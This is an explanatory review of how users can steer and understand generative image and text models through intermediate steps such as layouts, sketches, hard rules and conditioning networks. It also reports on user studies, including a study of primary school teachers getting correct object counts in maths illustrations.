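# Control and Explanation of Generative Models Through Intermediate Steps, Hard Rules and Conditioning Networks

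## What does it mean to control or explain a generative model?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from many examples, such as photographs, web pages, program code or recordings, and produces new items that resemble them. Most people control one by typing a prompt, a request in ordinary language. A prompt is quick to write, but it leaves much of the result unspecified and does not let the user see how the model produced it.

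Researchers and companies have added other ways to steer generative models. A person can look at an unfinished version of the work and correct it. A program can enforce a hard rule that no output may break. Engineers can also use conditioning, which means training the network to follow an extra input, such as a sketch or a plan of where each object goes. Each method may help a user get a better result, understand the result, or both.

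### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. During training, a program takes a clean image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

Here t is the noise level, and αₜ and σₜ set how much of the image and how much of the noise go into the mix. The network takes the noisy image, t and a condition c, usually the prompt in numerical form, and estimates the noise.

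Generation runs in the opposite direction and starts from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, written ε̂, and simple arithmetic then gives a guess at the finished image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ. The first guesses are blurry, so the program mixes the guess with a slightly smaller amount of noise, xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ε̂, and runs the network again. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) run Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 such steps. Like many current models, this model works on a compressed version of the image, which a second network expands into pixels at the end.

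*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes how the picture forms from coarse to fine. Yamamoto and colleagues could read the placement of objects, the lighting and the viewpoint from the network's internal state early on, while textures, clothing and exact identities became readable later. A user can exploit this order by changing the prompt halfway through. *PromptPaint* (Chung and Adar, 2023) gives the example of switching from a banana on the ground to a futuristic car, which produces a car in the shape of a banana.

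The prompt enters at every step, and a technique known as classifier-free guidance can strengthen its pull. Engineers blank out the prompt in a share of the training examples, typically one in ten, so that the same network learns to remove noise with a prompt and without one. During generation the program runs the network both ways and combines the two estimates:

ε̂ = ω·ε(xₜ, t, c) + (1 − ω)·ε(xₜ, t, ∅)

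When the weight ω is 1, the prompt has the same influence as in training. A higher weight exaggerates the prompt's effect, which brings the image closer to the request and usually reduces variety. This kind of guidance is soft, meaning that no weight guarantees that the image contains what the user asked for.

### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common way to build its vocabulary of tokens is to start from single characters, merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). The network learns to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. Training raises the probability of the token that came next.

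To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding the less likely candidates, then adds it to the text and runs the network again. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against describing this as predicting "the next best word", because the word is drawn at random. Each draw also affects later ones. If a model is writing an arithmetic problem for schoolchildren and happens to draw "trays" after "3", the rest of the problem will probably be about trays.

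### What a prompt leaves open

Both kinds of model must return a complete result from an incomplete request. Every pixel needs a colour, whether or not the user mentioned one. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "a photo of flowers", which doesn't specify the background or the colour and shape of the flowers. In a simpler case from Yamamoto and colleagues, "capital letter a" produced a dark green letter, though the prompt mentioned no colour.

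Some of these details come from chance. The program generates its starting noise from a number called the seed, and changing the seed usually changes the picture. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) kept the noise fixed and changed only the number of objects in the prompt. Much of the composition stayed the same, whereas a new seed produced a different one.

Other details hardly vary from one output to the next, because they are defaults that the network learned from its training data. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a request for "a wedding cake", which may always produce a tall, tiered, white one. Trying again can change details that came from chance, but it does little to change these defaults.

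Prompts for text models have the same gaps. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. In its example, a developer builds a travel adviser and writes careful instructions about its task and tone, but doesn't mention visas or the weather. When a traveller asks for a week in China in July, the adviser may or may not remind them about entry rules, and the developer does not control whether it does.

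*When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes three tools a teacher could use to illustrate a school problem in which pupils work out the total number of cupcakes on 3 trays of 2. With the first tool, the teacher only writes prompts. The image has the wrong number of cupcakes, so the teacher brushes over part of it, asks for one more cupcake and waits for a new version.

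The prompt stated the numbers, but the model did not follow them. The prompt also did not say whether the trays stand in a row, whether the viewer looks from above or from the side, or how far apart the cupcakes are. These choices matter in a classroom, where a child who counts correctly will get five if one cupcake is hidden behind another.

### Pipelines, intermediates and renderers

Chung and Adar attribute much of the difficulty to end-to-end generation, in which the model turns a prompt into an image and the user has little chance to intervene along the way. Comic artists, by contrast, sketch first, then lay down flat colours, add shadows, draw backgrounds and finish with special effects. They can judge and correct the page after each step.

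A pipeline is a generator that works in separate stages, each passing its result to the next. The result of any stage before the last is an intermediate. It may be a written plan, a sketch or a layout, which is a list of labelled boxes showing where each object goes. A partly denoised image also counts, since the guess x̂₀ exists at every step and a program can display it. The last stage is the renderer, which turns an intermediate into the finished output. A renderer can be a neural network that generates an image from a layout, or an ordinary drawing program that places a ready-made picture of a cupcake in every box marked "cupcake".

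Some recent commercial systems plan an image before generating it. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI launched in 2026, runs a reasoning stage first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* adds that this stage plans the composition and works out spatial relationships. Such planning may well improve the picture, but it allows inspection only if the user can see the plan and change it before generation continues.

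### Control and explanation

Control is the degree to which a user can get the output they intend. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this by treating a conversation with a model as a process that starts from a first prompt and receives further prompts as inputs. A readout function turns each output into a measured value, such as the number of cars in an image.

- A value is *reachable* from a given first prompt if some sequence of further inputs produces it.
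- The model is *controllable* over a set of values if, after some number of turns, every first prompt can reach all of them.
- *Calibration* means that the output is a direct function of the input, so that asking for six gives six.

Reachability alone is a low bar. A model that draws six cupcakes once in ten thousand attempts can reach six, which is no use to a teacher with a lesson to prepare. Cheng and colleagues therefore ignore values that turn up with a probability below a threshold p, and they work out how many samples m it takes to find the rest. With N possible values and an accepted risk δ of missing one, the requirement is

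m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

For ten possible counts, with p and δ both at 5%, that comes to 104 images. The result describes what the model can do under a chosen range of prompts. Control in the everyday sense also includes whether a particular user gets the model to do it, with the words they think of and the time they have.

Explaining a generative model's output means saying why it has the features it has. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) defines explainability as understanding how specific inputs, such as the words of a prompt, influence the output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) likewise looks for what in the prompt leads the output to show a given characteristic. Both definitions cover only the input, but a full explanation also has to consider the starting noise, the training data and any intermediate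 steps, since these can also be the reason for a feature. An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually caused the output, which a plausible explanation may fail to do.

A user can have control without explanation. Suppose the teacher asks for twenty images, finds one with two cupcakes on every tray and throws the others away. The teacher now has a picture for the lesson but has learned nothing about why the other nineteen went wrong.

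A person can also explain an output without being able to control it. Suppose a technician regenerates the picture from the same noise with a different number in the prompt, and the trays stay in the same diagonal line. The technician then tries several new seeds, and the line disappears. This is fair evidence that the diagonal came from the noise. If the service sets the seed automatically and doesn't let users change it, the teacher now knows why the trays slant but still cannot straighten them.

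### Three ways to get six cupcakes

**Inspecting the layout.** In Li and colleagues' second tool, a language model first turns the word problem into a layout with three boxes for trays, each containing two boxes for cupcakes. The teacher sees the boxes on a canvas and can move, resize, recolour, add or delete them. A missing cupcake is easy to spot here and takes seconds to fix. When the teacher confirms the layout, the program converts it into a written specification and a screenshot. It sends both, along with the original problem, to an image model, which still has to carry out the approved plan.

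**A hard rule on the count.** A program can check the layout without help from the teacher. The rule should require three trays with exactly two cupcake boxes inside each, because a rule that only required six cupcakes would also allow trays with three, two and one. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations* (2026) describes a checker for arithmetic pictures that looks for a wrong number of objects, boxes that stick out of the image and a faulty file format. If it finds an error, it sends the old layout back to the language model with a description of the problem. This loop enforces a hard rule only if the program never passes on a layout that still fails. Constrained decoding instead prevents the error by blocking the tokens that would add a third cupcake to a tray, while projection replaces a faulty result with the nearest one that satisfies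 the rule.

A strict rule guarantees only what it checks. If the renderer is a neural network, a layout with six cupcake boxes can still become a picture with seven cupcakes. Checking the picture itself would require a program that counts cupcakes in pixels, and such a program can miscount. Using an ordinary drawing program as the renderer mostly avoids this problem. The third tool that Li and colleagues describe takes this approach. Each tray and cupcake is a separate graphic object, and no image model alters the picture after the first draft.

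**A conditioned network.** Engineers train the renderer itself on many images paired with their layouts, so that it learns to put a cupcake where the layout has a cupcake box. In the notation used earlier, the condition c now contains the boxes as well as the prompt, and it influences every denoising step. ControlNet is a well-known design of this kind for inputs such as edge maps. The teacher would supply or approve a layout once and could then render it in several styles. Training can give the renderer a strong tendency to match the boxes, but no program checks the finished picture and rejects it if it contains a stray cupcake.

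### What one can measure and what users report

Anyone can check some parts of control, for example by counting the cupcakes in the finished image or comparing each one with its box in the layout. The second comparison measures condition fidelity, which is how closely the output matches the condition or approved intermediate that the renderer received. An output can be faithful and still be incorrect. If the teacher overlooks a tray that wrongly has three cupcake boxes, a renderer that follows the layout exactly will draw the wrong number of cupcakes.

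Other parts exist only in the user's judgement, so researchers have to ask users about them. Li and colleagues had teachers rate statements such as "The tool behaved in ways I expected" on a seven-point scale. They also checked whether the image matched the number of objects in the problem, both by asking the teachers and by counting the objects by hand. Chung and Adar were interested in ownership, the sense that the finished picture is one's own work. They argue that painting satisfies people partly because they change something in the world by their own action, and that typing a prompt takes some of that action away.

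Ratings like these matter because a teacher who dislikes a tool will stop using it, however well it counts. But they are weak evidence about the output, since a teacher may trust a tool that miscounts or feel lost using one that gets every picture right. Explanation calls for the same caution, because a user who says a tool is predictable is reporting a feeling. To find out whether the user can predict it, a researcher has to ask them what the next edit will do, run the edit and compare the result with their answer.

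## What intermediate steps can a user see and change?

Some intermediate steps, such as layouts, are easy to read but leave a lot out, while others, such as half-denoised images, contain the whole picture but are hard to read. They also differ in how the program handles an edit, when it has to keep part of the old result and recompute the rest.

### Layouts

A language model can write a layout, as in the teachers' tool, but so can a smaller network. *SLayR* (Braunstein, Petekkaya and colleagues, 2024) trains one to turn a short prompt such as "a park" or "a beach" into a layout of up to 30 boxes. The network works much like a diffusion model for images, except that it removes noise from a list of boxes instead of a picture. Each entry holds a box's position and size, numbers that encode what the object is, and an opacity. When the denoising ends, the program discards every box with an opacity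 below 0.5, so the number of objects can vary between scenes.

The user can then add, move, replace or remove boxes before an existing layout-to-image model renders the scene. To edit a finished image, the user changes a box in the layout, and the program reruns the renderer with the original prompt and seed.

Braunstein and colleagues report that, even with the same seed, the edits "are not totally isolated to the altered objects". Moving a lamp may also change how the curtains look, because the renderer recomputes the whole picture and its noise estimate for one area depends on what is in the others. They illustrate such edits with a few examples, so the typical size of the side effects is unclear, and they suggest a better renderer as the remedy.

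The words on the boxes are also slightly misleading. The renderer receives the string of numbers for each object, and the program looks up the closest word only to show it to the user. A box marked "plant" could therefore have a more specific meaning that the user can't see.

A user can also fix some of the boxes and have the network fill in the rest. After each denoising step, the program overwrites the fixed entries:

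layout ← (1 − M) ⊙ (network's layout) + M ⊙ (user's layout with noise)

M is 1 for every entry that the user has fixed and 0 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The program adds as much noise to the user's entries as the rest of the layout has at that step. The network processes all the boxes together, so the free ones can adapt to the fixed ones. The added noise shrinks to zero by the last step, so the fixed boxes end up exactly where the user put them in the layout, but the finished image is not guaranteed to match.

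### Sketches that gain detail in stages

A layout does not specify the shape of the objects, the viewpoint, the lighting or the colours. *Creo* (De Simone, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) lets users decide these step by step, from a rough sketch to a high-resolution image. At each stage, users can make changes by hand or with AI help.

The sketch is deliberately rough. A finished-looking first image contains many details that the user hasn't thought about yet, and De Simone and colleagues argue that these can anchor the user too early. Later edits then feel like repairs to someone else's picture. A sketch is easier to change because it looks provisional.

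Creo protects earlier decisions in two ways. The user can lock a decision, so that later edits affect only the regions or attributes they are meant for. The system also applies the difference between the old and new versions instead of regenerating the whole image. If a user has settled the furniture in a room and then tries several kinds of lighting, regenerating the room each time might move a chair slightly, and these shifts could add up. Applying only the difference reduces this drift.

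Participants felt more ownership of the images they made with Creo than of those they made with a tool that generates the finished image in one go, because they could trace how their own decisions had built up the picture. The Creo images were also less alike, which De Simone and colleagues measured with embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images close together. Both results fit the idea that people who make more of the decisions end up with more personal pictures. But Creo differs from the one-shot tool in its stages, locks, rough sketches and method of editing, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these caused the results. Greater variety also doesn't prove that each image was closer to what its user wanted.

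Other evidence on ownership is mixed. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) gave eight people controls over the system before generation starts. They generally felt that the controls supported their agency, but only half reported a strong sense of ownership. One participant felt that authorship had not changed, "because I am still the author regardless". All eight people who tried PromptPaint, the painting tool by Chung and Adar, felt some ownership of their pictures, though one novice gave most of the credit to the AI. People's sense of ownership over a picture seems to depend on their attitude and skill as well as on the number of steps they can control.

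### Views of an object before the 3D model

Generating a 3D object takes longer than generating a picture, and the result is harder to repair by prompting. Huang, Shamir and colleagues (2026), in *HANDMADE*, therefore place a checkpoint before the last stage. The process goes as follows:

1. The user draws a rough object in virtual reality, with a different colour for each part, then names the parts and describes them.
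2. The program renders the drawing from the front, left, back and right, and sends these four views to ChatGPT Images 2.0 along with the descriptions.
3. The image model returns several sets of clean pictures of the object from the same four sides. Some sets follow the drawing closely, while others rely more on the text.
4. The user inspects the pictures, asks for changes in words if necessary, and selects between one and four views.
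5. Another model turns the selected views into a textured 3D surface, which takes about 45 seconds.

The model in the last step doesn't accept text. The user's words can reach it only through the pictures, so the user can see nearly everything it works from. In the teachers' layout tool, by contrast, the image model could still follow the original word problem instead of the approved boxes.

The user can also combine views from different candidates, such as the front view from one and the back view from another. In five sessions of the main study, participants combined views they had asked the AI to adjust with views they had left alone.

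In that study, 18 people looked at a school chair with a writing tablet and a basket under the seat, then reproduced it from memory twice, once by drawing in virtual reality and once on a tablet computer. They rated the four views as helpful for deciding whether and how to revise, with averages of 4.61 and 4.44 out of 5. Across the 36 sessions they made 53 revisions. Twelve were requests in words, all about shape, the relation between parts or consistency between views, and none were for a different colour or style. One participant went back to the drawing to remove a piece of the frame that was hard to identify in words.

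Huang and colleagues compared the two ways of drawing, and the surfaces that began as virtual reality drawings were on average 8.3% closer to the real chair. Both groups of sessions included the checkpoint, so the high ratings show that people liked having it but not how much it improved the chairs.

In a separate test on 20 designs, the form of the intermediate affected how closely the result followed the user's drawing. When the last stage received four views, 79% of the points in the drawing had a generated surface close by. With only one view, this fell to 72%, because a single picture hides the back of the object. With text alone, it was 65%.

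Approving good views doesn't guarantee a good object, because the last model can smooth away thin parts, merge nearby parts or fill in holes. One person in an earlier pilot study was happy with the pictures but not with the 3D model made from them.

### Partly denoised images

PromptPaint shows the picture while the diffusion model is still removing noise from it. The user can pause, roll back to an earlier step, choose another prompt and continue from there. This is technically a small change, since the program only replaces the numbers that represent the prompt from that step onwards. The tool also records the paths the user has tried, so they can return to an old version and branch off from it.

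Chung and Adar compared switching the prompt midway with other ways of adding something to an image, such as mixing two prompts from the start. They generated 4,368 pairs of images and asked crowd workers how clearly the new element appeared and how much of the original remained. Switching midway preserved the original best but added the new element least clearly. Switching earlier added more of the new element but preserved less of the original. Sometimes even an early switch changed very little.

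Users had difficulty knowing when to switch. Five of the eight participants found this the hardest function in the tool because they couldn't tell what a noisy image would become. Chung and Adar suggest building models that go from large, blocky pixels to small ones. A user who saw blond blocks where the hair should be could then recolour them before the model filled in the strands.

*Noise Pilot* (Smith, Almeda and colleagues, 2026) lets artists rearrange the denoising process itself, shown as a diagram of connected blocks. For example, an artist can have the model estimate the noise twice at each step, with a different constraint each time, and combine the two estimates to create an optical illusion. Nine artists used the tool for two weeks, and some made images that they could not have got from prompts alone. The tool is meant for people who combine art with computing, and they need to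 understand how diffusion works, which is much more than they would need to know to use a layout.

### Training a model to have readable stages

*Trajectory Forcing* (Kocabas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the readability problem by training a model to pass through stages that a person can recognize, instead of displaying whatever an ordinary model computes halfway.

The training starts from DINOv2, an existing network that turns an image into a grid of cells, each described by a string of numbers called a feature. Cells with similar content have similar features. A program groups the cells into object and background, then divides the object into parts and the parts into smaller parts. At each of these three levels it gives every cell the average feature of its group. The result is a series of simplified images, from two flat regions to a patchwork of small ones, with the full image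 as the fourth and last level. The model then learns to produce each level from random noise and the level before it:

z⁽ˡ⁾ = f(noise, l, z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, c)

Here z⁽ˡ⁾ is the grid of features at level l, and c is the condition, in this case a category such as a type of bird. The first level has no predecessor, so the model starts from noise and the category. Each level needs only one run of the network, so the whole image takes four runs.

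After each run, a second network turns the grid into a picture for the user to inspect. The user can replace the feature of a region with one from elsewhere in the image or from another image, for instance to give a bird a different wing. They can also move the boundary between two regions to make a part larger or smaller. The model then regenerates the finer levels from the edited grid and leaves the coarser ones unchanged.

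In SLayR, the readable stage passes its output to a renderer that was trained separately, and the user sees none of the renderer's many denoising steps. In Trajectory Forcing, the preview is a picture of the same numbers that the next level receives, which already include appearance as well as position. The next level can still depart from them, because the model has learned to follow the previous level but no hard rule forces it to. Kocabas and colleagues checked how often this happens and found that smaller regions nearly always stayed inside the larger region they belonged to.

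A developer who adds a stage in front of an existing model can later swap in a better model. Braunstein and colleagues, for example, tried their layouts with four renderers. Trajectory Forcing, by contrast, requires training a new image model, and its levels are fixed after training. So far it generates images by category and doesn't take text prompts. Its method of finding the object assumes one is near the centre of the image, and the coarsest previews may be hard to read in cluttered scenes. The regions have no names, so a user has to recognize a wing by looking at it.

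### What the program keeps and what it computes again

The simplest option after an edit is to rerun every later stage. HandMade does this when the user changes a view, and Trajectory Forcing does it when the user changes a region. Rerunning lets the later stages adapt to the change, but it can also alter things the user liked.

A tool can also protect an area of the picture. In PromptPaint, the user brushes over the part they want to change. At every denoising step, the program replaces everything outside that area with the existing picture, adding the right amount of noise for that step. This keeps the outside unchanged while the model fills in the inside, using the surroundings as context. A setting called "overcoat" determines how much of the old content survives inside the area. With K steps and an overcoat of o per cent, the program keeps the old content there for the first (1 − o/100)·K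 steps, then lets the new prompt change it. With 50 steps and an overcoat of 40%, the new prompt gets only the last 20 steps, after the overall form has largely settled.

The eight participants rated this function the most helpful for control, but with so few people the differences between functions are uncertain. Some of the new figures it produced were incomplete or didn't match the style or perspective of the rest of the picture.

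Such mismatches are hard to avoid altogether, because a change in one place should often affect another. If a user moves a lamp, the light on the wall should move with it, but a locked wall would keep the old glow. Some of the side effects that Braunstein and colleagues noticed may be useful in this way, while others are accidents. A program that receives only the information about which box has moved can't easily tell them apart, so the user needs a way to indicate how strictly each part should stay the same.

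*Block and Detail* (2024) uses two kinds of pencil stroke as an intermediate step that the user can see and change. The user draws blocking strokes for parts that are still approximate and detail strokes for parts that are settled. The program first generates an image that follows all the strokes, then adds noise again around the blocking strokes and regenerates those areas. The approximate parts can vary from one version to the next while the settled parts stay the same.

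### Why an early edit changes more

Each stage of a pipeline builds on the earlier ones. If a user moves the horizon in a sketch, the colours, shadows and textures must all change too, whereas changing a roof's texture, which comes last, affects no other stage. Early stages also tend to settle the large decisions, such as what the object is and where it stands.

Changing a diffusion model's prompt has more effect early in generation than late, partly because the guess at the finished image is calculated as x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ. If the new prompt shifts the noise estimate ε̂, the guess shifts σₜ/αₜ times as far. Near the start there is much more noise than image, so this ratio is large, about 10 when σₜ = 0.995 and αₜ = 0.1. Near the end the two values are reversed and the ratio is about 0.1, so a shift of the same size in ε̂ has a hundredth of the effect. A late change also has fewer steps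 left in which its shifts could add up.

Kocabas and colleagues measured the effect in Trajectory Forcing by comparing images before and after an edit, using only the pixels the user had not touched. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images.

| Level of the edit | Replacing a region's content | Moving a region's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Object or background | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Part | 0.84 | 0.93 |
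| Smaller part | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In both columns, earlier edits disturb the rest of the image more. An object is usually bigger than one of its parts, so some of the difference probably comes from the edit's size rather than its timing. The type of edit also matters, since moving the boundary of a whole object disturbed the rest of the picture less than replacing the content of a single part, even though the boundary edit came a level earlier.

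It therefore makes sense for users to settle the composition before polishing the details. They can still change it later, but without locks they can lose most of the work they did after settling it.

### How many stages, and who makes the first draft

More stages give the user more places to intervene but also more to look at. Two of the people who tried PromptPaint found some of its controls too manual, and two wanted to see many results at once instead of working on a single canvas. Extra stages are worth having only if each one shows a decision that people recognize. Kocabas and colleagues contrast the four levels of Trajectory Forcing with Next Visual Granularity, an earlier model that builds an image in nine levels by repeatedly splitting regions in two. Those nine levels are harder to read because they don't correspond to objects and parts, and the model needs 184 network runs where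 Trajectory Forcing needs four.

In HandMade, the user fills the first stage by putting on a headset and drawing. SLayR has the model fill it, which saves effort but makes the quality of the first draft important. When Braunstein and colleagues gave one-word prompts to existing tools that plan layouts with a language model, about two thirds of the results were a single box labelled with the prompt. In such a case, a user who asked for a street would get one box marked "street" and have nothing to rearrange. They also had 60 people rate images from several layout generators, and SLayR offered the best balance between plausibility and variety.

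Even a good first draft can narrow the user's thinking. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) describes a system that begins with nine ideas, each with a title, a description and a small picture, and generates a full image only after the user picks one. AutoSketch, by Bailey, Jones and colleagues, completes a drawing that the user has begun. Their BackSketch turns a generated image into a sketch, at one of several levels of detail, which the user can edit by hand and use to generate a new image. Because this sketch is made from the finished first image, it affects only the next one.

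The system can also ask questions before it drafts anything. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, clarifying questions were the only feature that all eight participants rated as giving them more agency than the tools they already used. A participant in HandMade's pilot study also wanted the system to "ask back about the details of the shape".

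## Do users get better images when they can inspect the steps?

In a study that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, teachers got the number of objects right far more often when they edited a layout before a program generated the picture than when they only wrote prompts. They did better still with a tool that used an ordinary drawing program instead of an image model to make the picture. The study offers some of the clearest evidence on inspection because anyone can check the results by counting the objects. Studies of posters, slides and artwork have no such test and depend more on what people say about their own pictures.

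### The teacher study

Li and colleagues recruited 24 primary school mathematics teachers, with an average of ten and a half years of experience, through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. During a video call of about 70 minutes, each teacher used three tools for about 12 minutes each. Teachers could control the image before generation with the prompting tool, during generation with the layout tool, and after generation with the drawing tool, which has movable icons.

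GPT-5 interpreted the text, and GPT-image-1.5 generated the pictures in the prompting and layout tools. The drawing tool runs on Math2Visual, in which a language model turns the word problem into a structured description. A conventional program then draws the picture from that description, and the same description always gives the same drawing.

The teachers received four word problems for each tool, covering addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The order of the tools varied between teachers so that practice or tiredness would not favour one tool. After using each tool, the teachers rated ten statements from 1 to 7. The researchers later counted the objects in the images by hand.

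| | Prompting tool | Layout tool | Drawing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the right number of objects | 11 of 90 (12%) | 70 of 117 (60%) | 91 of 93 (98%) |
| "The image matched the number of objects" (average rating) | 3.33 | 5.75 | 6.79 |
| "The tool behaved in ways I expected" (average rating) | 4.29 | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The drawing tool scored reliably higher than the other two tools on both ratings in the table. Editing a layout made correct images about five times as common, but the teachers' predictability ratings for the layout and prompting tools did not differ reliably.

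Ratings on the other eight statements did not differ reliably between the tools. These statements covered ease of use, confidence, mental effort, frustration, how well the tool conveyed the mathematics, comfort with using the pictures in class, new ideas and willingness to use the tool again. The tools may still have differed in these respects, because the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Li and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect an effect of f = 0.6, and by convention 0.4 counts as large. The drawing tool had the best average on six of the eight statements, and the difference in confidence was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

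The percentages are per image, not per problem. With 24 teachers and four problems, there were at most 96 tasks per tool, but the layout tool produced 117 images, so some teachers must have generated more than one image for the same problem. A teacher who got the count right on the third attempt completed the task but added two failures to the total.

This could make the layout tool look worse than it was, but it can't explain the whole gap. If the teachers attempted all 96 tasks and every correct image belonged to a different task, they would have got a correct image for 73% of the tasks with the layout tool and 11% with the prompting tool, so the order of the tools would stay the same.

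### Why the teachers had to check pictures whose layout they had approved

GPT-image-1.5 receives an approved layout only as a written description and a screenshot. The layout influences the picture, but nothing forces the model to draw one cupcake per box, and no program checks the picture against the layout.

Some of the 47 incorrect images may have come from layouts that were already wrong. But seven teachers described objects that went missing or appeared in unexpected places when the model generated the image. Fifteen liked being able to specify a layout but still felt they had to verify the image.

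The layout therefore gave the teachers one more thing to check. It also did little to help them fix a bad picture. If the image model did not follow part of a correct layout, the teacher could only try again or change the layout.

Image models are still unreliable at counting. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on requests for 1 to 100 objects, scoring an exact count as 1. Even for 25 or fewer objects of a single kind, the best commercial system stayed below 0.75, and every system got worse as the number rose. The commercial results come from different dates between January 2025 and July 2026. The OpenAI results are from early 2025 and are for an older model, DALL-E 3, so they don't describe the model that the teachers used.

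Wadhwa and colleagues also suggest why a layout could help. Suppose a picture has room for M separate objects, and the generator places n objects at random without considering where the others are. Two objects that land in the same place merge into one. When n is small compared with M, the average number of missing objects is about

n(n − 1) / 2M

With room for 100 objects, a request for six would lose 0.15 of an object on average, while a request for twenty would lose 1.9. If the generator deliberately chooses an unused place with probability λ, the average loss is multiplied by (1 − λ). A layout can raise λ by giving each object its own place. The loss disappears only at λ = 1, which would require the model to follow the layout every time.

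In line with this idea, requests for a grid scored 0.45 on average, against 0.31 for objects in a scene and 0.32 for a random arrangement. But the formula accounts only for missing objects, so an extra cupcake needs another explanation, such as a pattern the model learned from its training images.

### Did the timing help, or the drawing program?

The layout and drawing tools differ in when teachers can intervene and in how they produce the picture. A conventional program draws as many icons as it is told to, so we can't tell from the teacher study how much of the rise from 60% to 98% came from editing the picture afterwards rather than from removing the image model.

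Tests of the drawing program without a user suggest that the program itself accounts for most of the correct pictures. *Generating Pedagogically Meaningful Visuals for Math Word Problems* (Wang, Rutkiewicz et al., 2025) introduced Math2Visual and checked the structured descriptions that language models wrote for 257 problems. o3-mini got all the operations and quantities right in 91% of them, or 97% when it also received the calculation that solves the problem. At a rate of 91%, about 85 of the 93 pictures in the teacher study would have been correct before any teacher changed them. This is a rough estimate because the teacher study used different problems and a different language model.

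A separate team obtained a similar result with an extended version of the program. In *Math2Visual-X*, Maduranga, Munasinghe and colleagues (2026) had primary school teachers and trainee teachers rate pictures for 100 problems, many of them about counting, comparing sizes or continuing a pattern. Nobody edited the pictures. The drawing program's pictures scored 4.82 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.74 for Google's Nano Banana and 3.50 for OpenAI's GPT Image.

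Math2Visual's drawing style also makes it easier to show quantities correctly. When a quantity is greater than ten, it draws a single icon with the number on top. For a problem about 88 flowers, it draws one flower and prints "88", whereas an image model that tries to show all 88 may draw too many or too few.

A fairer test of timing would have teachers edit layouts and send each one to both GPT-image-1.5 and the drawing program. Any difference between the two pictures would then come from the renderer. Li and colleagues attribute the drawing program's advantage more to the absence of hidden changes after the first draft than to the amount of control. In this respect, its canvas resembles a layout that is always rendered correctly.

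The comparison between the prompting and layout tools is better controlled, since both generate the final image with the same model. But the layout tool also uses a language model to plan the picture in detail. Some of the improvement from 12% to 60% may have come from this plan itself rather than from teachers inspecting it.

Direct editing still made mistakes easy to fix. Thirteen teachers noted that copying or deleting one icon didn't change the rest of the picture. With the prompting tool, twelve teachers could often see what was wrong but didn't know how to word the correction or whether a new prompt would cause another problem.

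The teachers wanted to use the drawing tool only for some tasks. Several preferred prompts for finding ideas and layouts for arranging groups, and saw the drawing tool as the safe choice for worksheets. Fifteen asked to generate a first version from a prompt and then edit individual objects.

### ReComposer

For a poster or a slide there is no correct number of objects to check. The user may not even know what they want until they have seen some options. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RECOMPOSER*, built a tool for this kind of work, which turns a request into an editable plan:

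1. The user describes the picture in a chat. A planner, which is a language model, asks about missing details and lists the assumptions it would otherwise make, such as the age of a character.
2. The planner divides the picture into plan elements, such as subject, composition, background, lighting, colours, style and lettering. It picks the ones that suit the task, so a flat icon doesn't get a lighting element.
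3. The user edits each element in a suitable way. They can drag objects around the composition, change colours on a palette or upload an example of a style. They can also ask the planner for a broad change, such as a "softer" picture, and review the edits it proposes.
4. The user sets an influence dial for each element.
5. The program combines the descriptions, preview pictures and dial settings into one long prompt and sends it to an image model.

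The dial has four positions. "None" leaves the element out, "guide" makes it a loose suggestion, "strong" is an instruction to follow it closely, and "locked" is an instruction to preserve it as exactly as possible. A designer could lock the drawing of a product and set the lighting to "guide" to see what the model produces. Even "locked" is soft guidance, because the program writes the setting into the prompt and the image model can still depart from it.

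Li, Ren and colleagues tried ReComposer with eight professionals who make images at work, including designers, a machine learning engineer and an account manager. All eight worked for the technology company where the team developed the tool. Each person brought a real task, such as stickers for a messaging app or a technical diagram, and worked on it with both ReComposer and an ordinary chat interface in a session of about an hour. The study balanced the order in which participants used the two interfaces.

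Six of the eight participants used the planner to correct the model's assumptions before it generated anything. One asked for a dark background, for example, and another made sure the people in a training picture resembled the actual workforce. Seven adjusted the influence dials. Six said they would like to use the tool at work, although none had used image generators for finished pictures before.

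### Do more edits mean more control?

Participants averaged 11.4 edits with ReComposer and 4.8 in the chat. Li, Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool supports how designers work, which is to try something, look at it and change it.

Their interviews offer some support for this view. In the chat, a small request such as "zoom in" could change the whole layout, and two people started a new conversation because the model had stopped making the changes they asked for, so a low number of edits can mean that someone gave up. In ReComposer, changing a colour takes a click and leaves the other elements of the plan alone. One designer found the range of options inviting and wanted to see what each change would do.

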